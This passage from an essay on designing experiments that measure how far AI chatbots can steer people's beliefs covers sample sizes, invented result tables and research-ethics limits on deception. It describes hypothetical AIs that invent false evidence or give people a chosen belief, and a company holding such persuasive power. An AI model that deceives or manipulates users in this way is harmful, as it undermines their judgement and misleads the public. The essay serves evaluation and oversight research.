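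Even if the rival removed all of a 5-point effect, 1,570 people per group would give only a 51% chance of detecting the change, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. If it removed 70% of the effect, each group would need about 6,300 people.

These figures explain why some published experiments could be so much smaller. For the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger and colleagues planned for 1,050 people, including 300 human persuaders. This gave them 90% power to detect the effect they expected, about 0.27 standard deviations, or 13 to 14 points near 50%. Hackenburg and colleagues did not calculate a sample size in advance for their tests against human experts, but they aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each type of human persuader, enough to detect a difference of about 6 points on a yes-or-no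 question.

The eight groups need a total of 18,840 people at the follow-up. About 69% of participants in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues answered again after five to ten months. At that rate, researchers would have to start with about 27,300 people. If each took half an hour in total and earned £12 an hour, as in those experiments, participants' pay would come to about £164,000. That is a lot for a university but probably not for a company about to release a model to millions of people.

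Adjusting for the answers people gave at the start of the experiment roughly halves the number of people needed if first and later answers have a correlation of 0.7. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this approach on six well-known experiments with more than 13,000 Americans, and favours it for most survey experiments. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) finds that combining certain methods can make persuasion experiments outside the laboratory much cheaper and less prone to bias.

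The evaluation is least sensitive in the free-choice groups, where people can decline the conversation. If 20% of people accept, a steering range of 5 points among them is 1 point across the whole group, and detecting it would take about 39,000 people per group. With 1,570 per group, researchers could reliably detect only a range of about 25 points among the people who accept.

### Four possible results

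Here are four sets of invented results for the factual question. Each figure is the percentage of people who believed, straight after the conversation, that deposit schemes reduce litter.

| Pattern | No conversation | Balanced information | AI for | AI against | AI for, then rival | AI against, then rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little effect | 50 | 58 | 51 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| Misleading | 50 | 58 | 57 | 42 | 52 | 41 |
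| Last word wins | 50 | 58 | 93 | 8 | 15 | 6 |
| Trusted expert | 50 | 94 | 94 | 7 | 92 | 5 |

If control means the power to produce a chosen belief, the standard is again that the AI succeeds with at least 90% of people, whichever side it argues.

| Pattern | Departure from informed belief | Power to produce a chosen belief | Bypassing of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little effect | Not detected | No | Not detected |
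| Misleading | Yes, when it argues against | No | Probably, if corrections restore belief |
| Last word wins | Yes, on both sides | Yes, until the rival replies | Unclear |
| Trusted expert | No, when it argues for | Yes | No, if it argues for the claim honestly |

In the "little effect" pattern, the 2-point steering range is within the margin of error, though opposite effects could still be cancelling out.

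The "misleading" AI is a poor persuader. When it argues against the claim, more than 40% of people still believe the claim. But the AI moves opinion 8 points further from the informed baseline, which is enough for control in Zaller's sense. If belief returns to 50% after the correction and doesn't change in the group that had no conversation, much of the effect probably depended on false claims.

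In the "last word wins" pattern, the AI's steering range falls from 85 points to 9 once people have read the campaigner's message. An experiment without the campaigner would have suggested that the AI had near-total control. The campaigner may have that control instead, but the experiment can't show this because the campaigner argued only one side.

The results after a month could also change the verdict. If an AI raised belief from 50% to 93% and kept the same share of that effect a month later as GPT-4o did in earlier experiments, belief would fall to between 65% and 68%, well below the 90% standard.

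The definitions classify the "trusted expert" differently. Suppose a company uses this AI only to argue for the claim, with accurate evidence and no pressure. Users end up with the belief they would have if well informed, and they reach it by using their judgement. By two of the definitions, nobody controls their belief. But the company could have produced the opposite belief in almost everyone, so it has the power to produce a chosen belief. Someone who wants to know whether the AI is misleading people now can be reassured, but a regulator deciding whether one company should have this much power still has reason for concern, because the company's owners or aims may change.

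Results may differ between the question of value, about fairness, and the factual question, about litter. If the AI can steer answers about fairness by 60 points but answers about litter by only 10, evidence seems to limit what it can make people believe. If it can steer both by 60 points, people are probably failing to tell its false claims from its true ones. As with other questions of value, the judgment about whether people's answers depart from informed belief deserves less weight for fairness than for litter.

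### What ethics rules out

The American Political Science Association's (APSA) *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, adopted in 2020, lists four kinds of deception: about who the researchers are, what they are doing, why they are doing it, and the state of the world. An AI that invents evidence about litter would deceive people about the state of the world. Restricting it to true claims would not entirely solve the problem, because APSA also counts literally true statements as deception if researchers intend them to mislead.

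APSA allows deception but asks researchers to consider whether the study needs it, whether people would refuse to take part if they knew about it, and whether researchers can explain everything afterwards. Deception that involves more than minimal harm requires exceptional justification.

Researchers could not ethically test the persuasion that matters most, such as whether an AI can persuade people with diabetes to stop taking insulin. Akbulut and colleagues instead used choices with little at stake, partly because slight harm to individuals could add up to serious harm across a society. But people may resist changing an important belief much more than an opinion about an invented supplement, so it is unclear how well the results apply to more dangerous targets.

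Ethical concerns also limit who can take part. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment that excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition and had the remaining participants imagine themselves in hypothetical situations. These precautions are sensible, but some of the people they protect may be the easiest to control. A narrow steering range among healthy volunteers is therefore weak evidence of how far a chatbot could steer someone during a breakdown.

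Covert persuasion is difficult to test because participants have to consent. Costello and colleagues warned participants that information in the study might be inaccurate. Shen and colleagues told participants at the start that they would not get all the details yet, and revealed the AI's hidden incentive at the end. Such warnings let researchers conceal the AI's aim without lying about the study, but may make participants more guarded than ordinary users.

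Some protections can also bias the results. APSA suggests that researchers who deceive people could ask for consent afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Suppose an AI persuades 600 people out of 1,000, and 100 of the 600 withdraw because they are annoyed that it lied. The measured success rate falls from 60% to 56%. Researchers should at least report how many people withdrew from each group, so that readers can work out how much the withdrawals could have changed the results.

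The month's delay before the correction is the hardest part of the design to justify. Correcting false claims within the same session, as Costello and colleagues did, would prevent researchers from measuring how long the AI's effect lasts. Waiting seems defensible only if participants are unlikely to act on the false belief in the meantime. Otherwise, researchers should correct it immediately, even though they will learn less.

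APSA says that researchers should generally not compromise political processes without the consent of the people directly involved. It makes an exception for laboratory experiments in which voluntary, informed participation happens to change someone's opinion and later their vote. Participants who don't know the AI's aim are not fully informed, so it would be safer to avoid any question that voters are about to decide.

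### Other questions, other days, other models

Since results for bottles may not hold for other topics, researchers could spread their participants over many topics to get a more representative average. But with a fixed number of participants, covering more topics makes the estimate for each one less precise. If 3,140 people were divided equally among 100 topics, each topic would have about 31 people, and the margin of error for its steering range would be about 25 points either way.

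If researchers tested the same person twice, with the AI arguing for the scheme on Monday and against it on Friday, the first test could affect the second. She would appear to be steerable if she agreed with the AI both times. But by Friday she would have heard Monday's arguments, and might have learned that the AI will argue for anything. If researchers had corrected Monday's false claims, she would also have had practice in doubting it.

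Using a new issue each time reduces this problem. In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants had about four conversations on average, generally on a different issue each time within a study. The researchers adjusted for the number of earlier conversations and found that the AI's lead over human persuaders also held in people's first session. This helps show how persuasive the AI is on average, but a person's answers about two issues can't show that the AI could have produced either belief about one of them.

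Models also change faster than follow-up studies can finish. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were still collecting data, so some of their results for Gemini 3 Pro come from Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator should ask the developer to keep a fixed version available until the study ends. When a new model replaces it, researchers can repeat the two groups that had an AI conversation and no rival. Comparing the old and new steering ranges again means comparing two differences, so testing the new model would take about 6,280 people to detect a change of 5 points. If the immediate results are similar, the old model's one-month results are probably still a reasonable guide.

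Outsiders may find it hard to check some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most transcripts with third parties, because the transcripts often contain personal data and someone could use those labelled with their persuasive effects to train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore published their numerical data but only 24 example conversations. Others can use such data to recalculate the average effects and steering ranges, but they would need to read what an AI wrote to tell whether it bypassed people's judgement.
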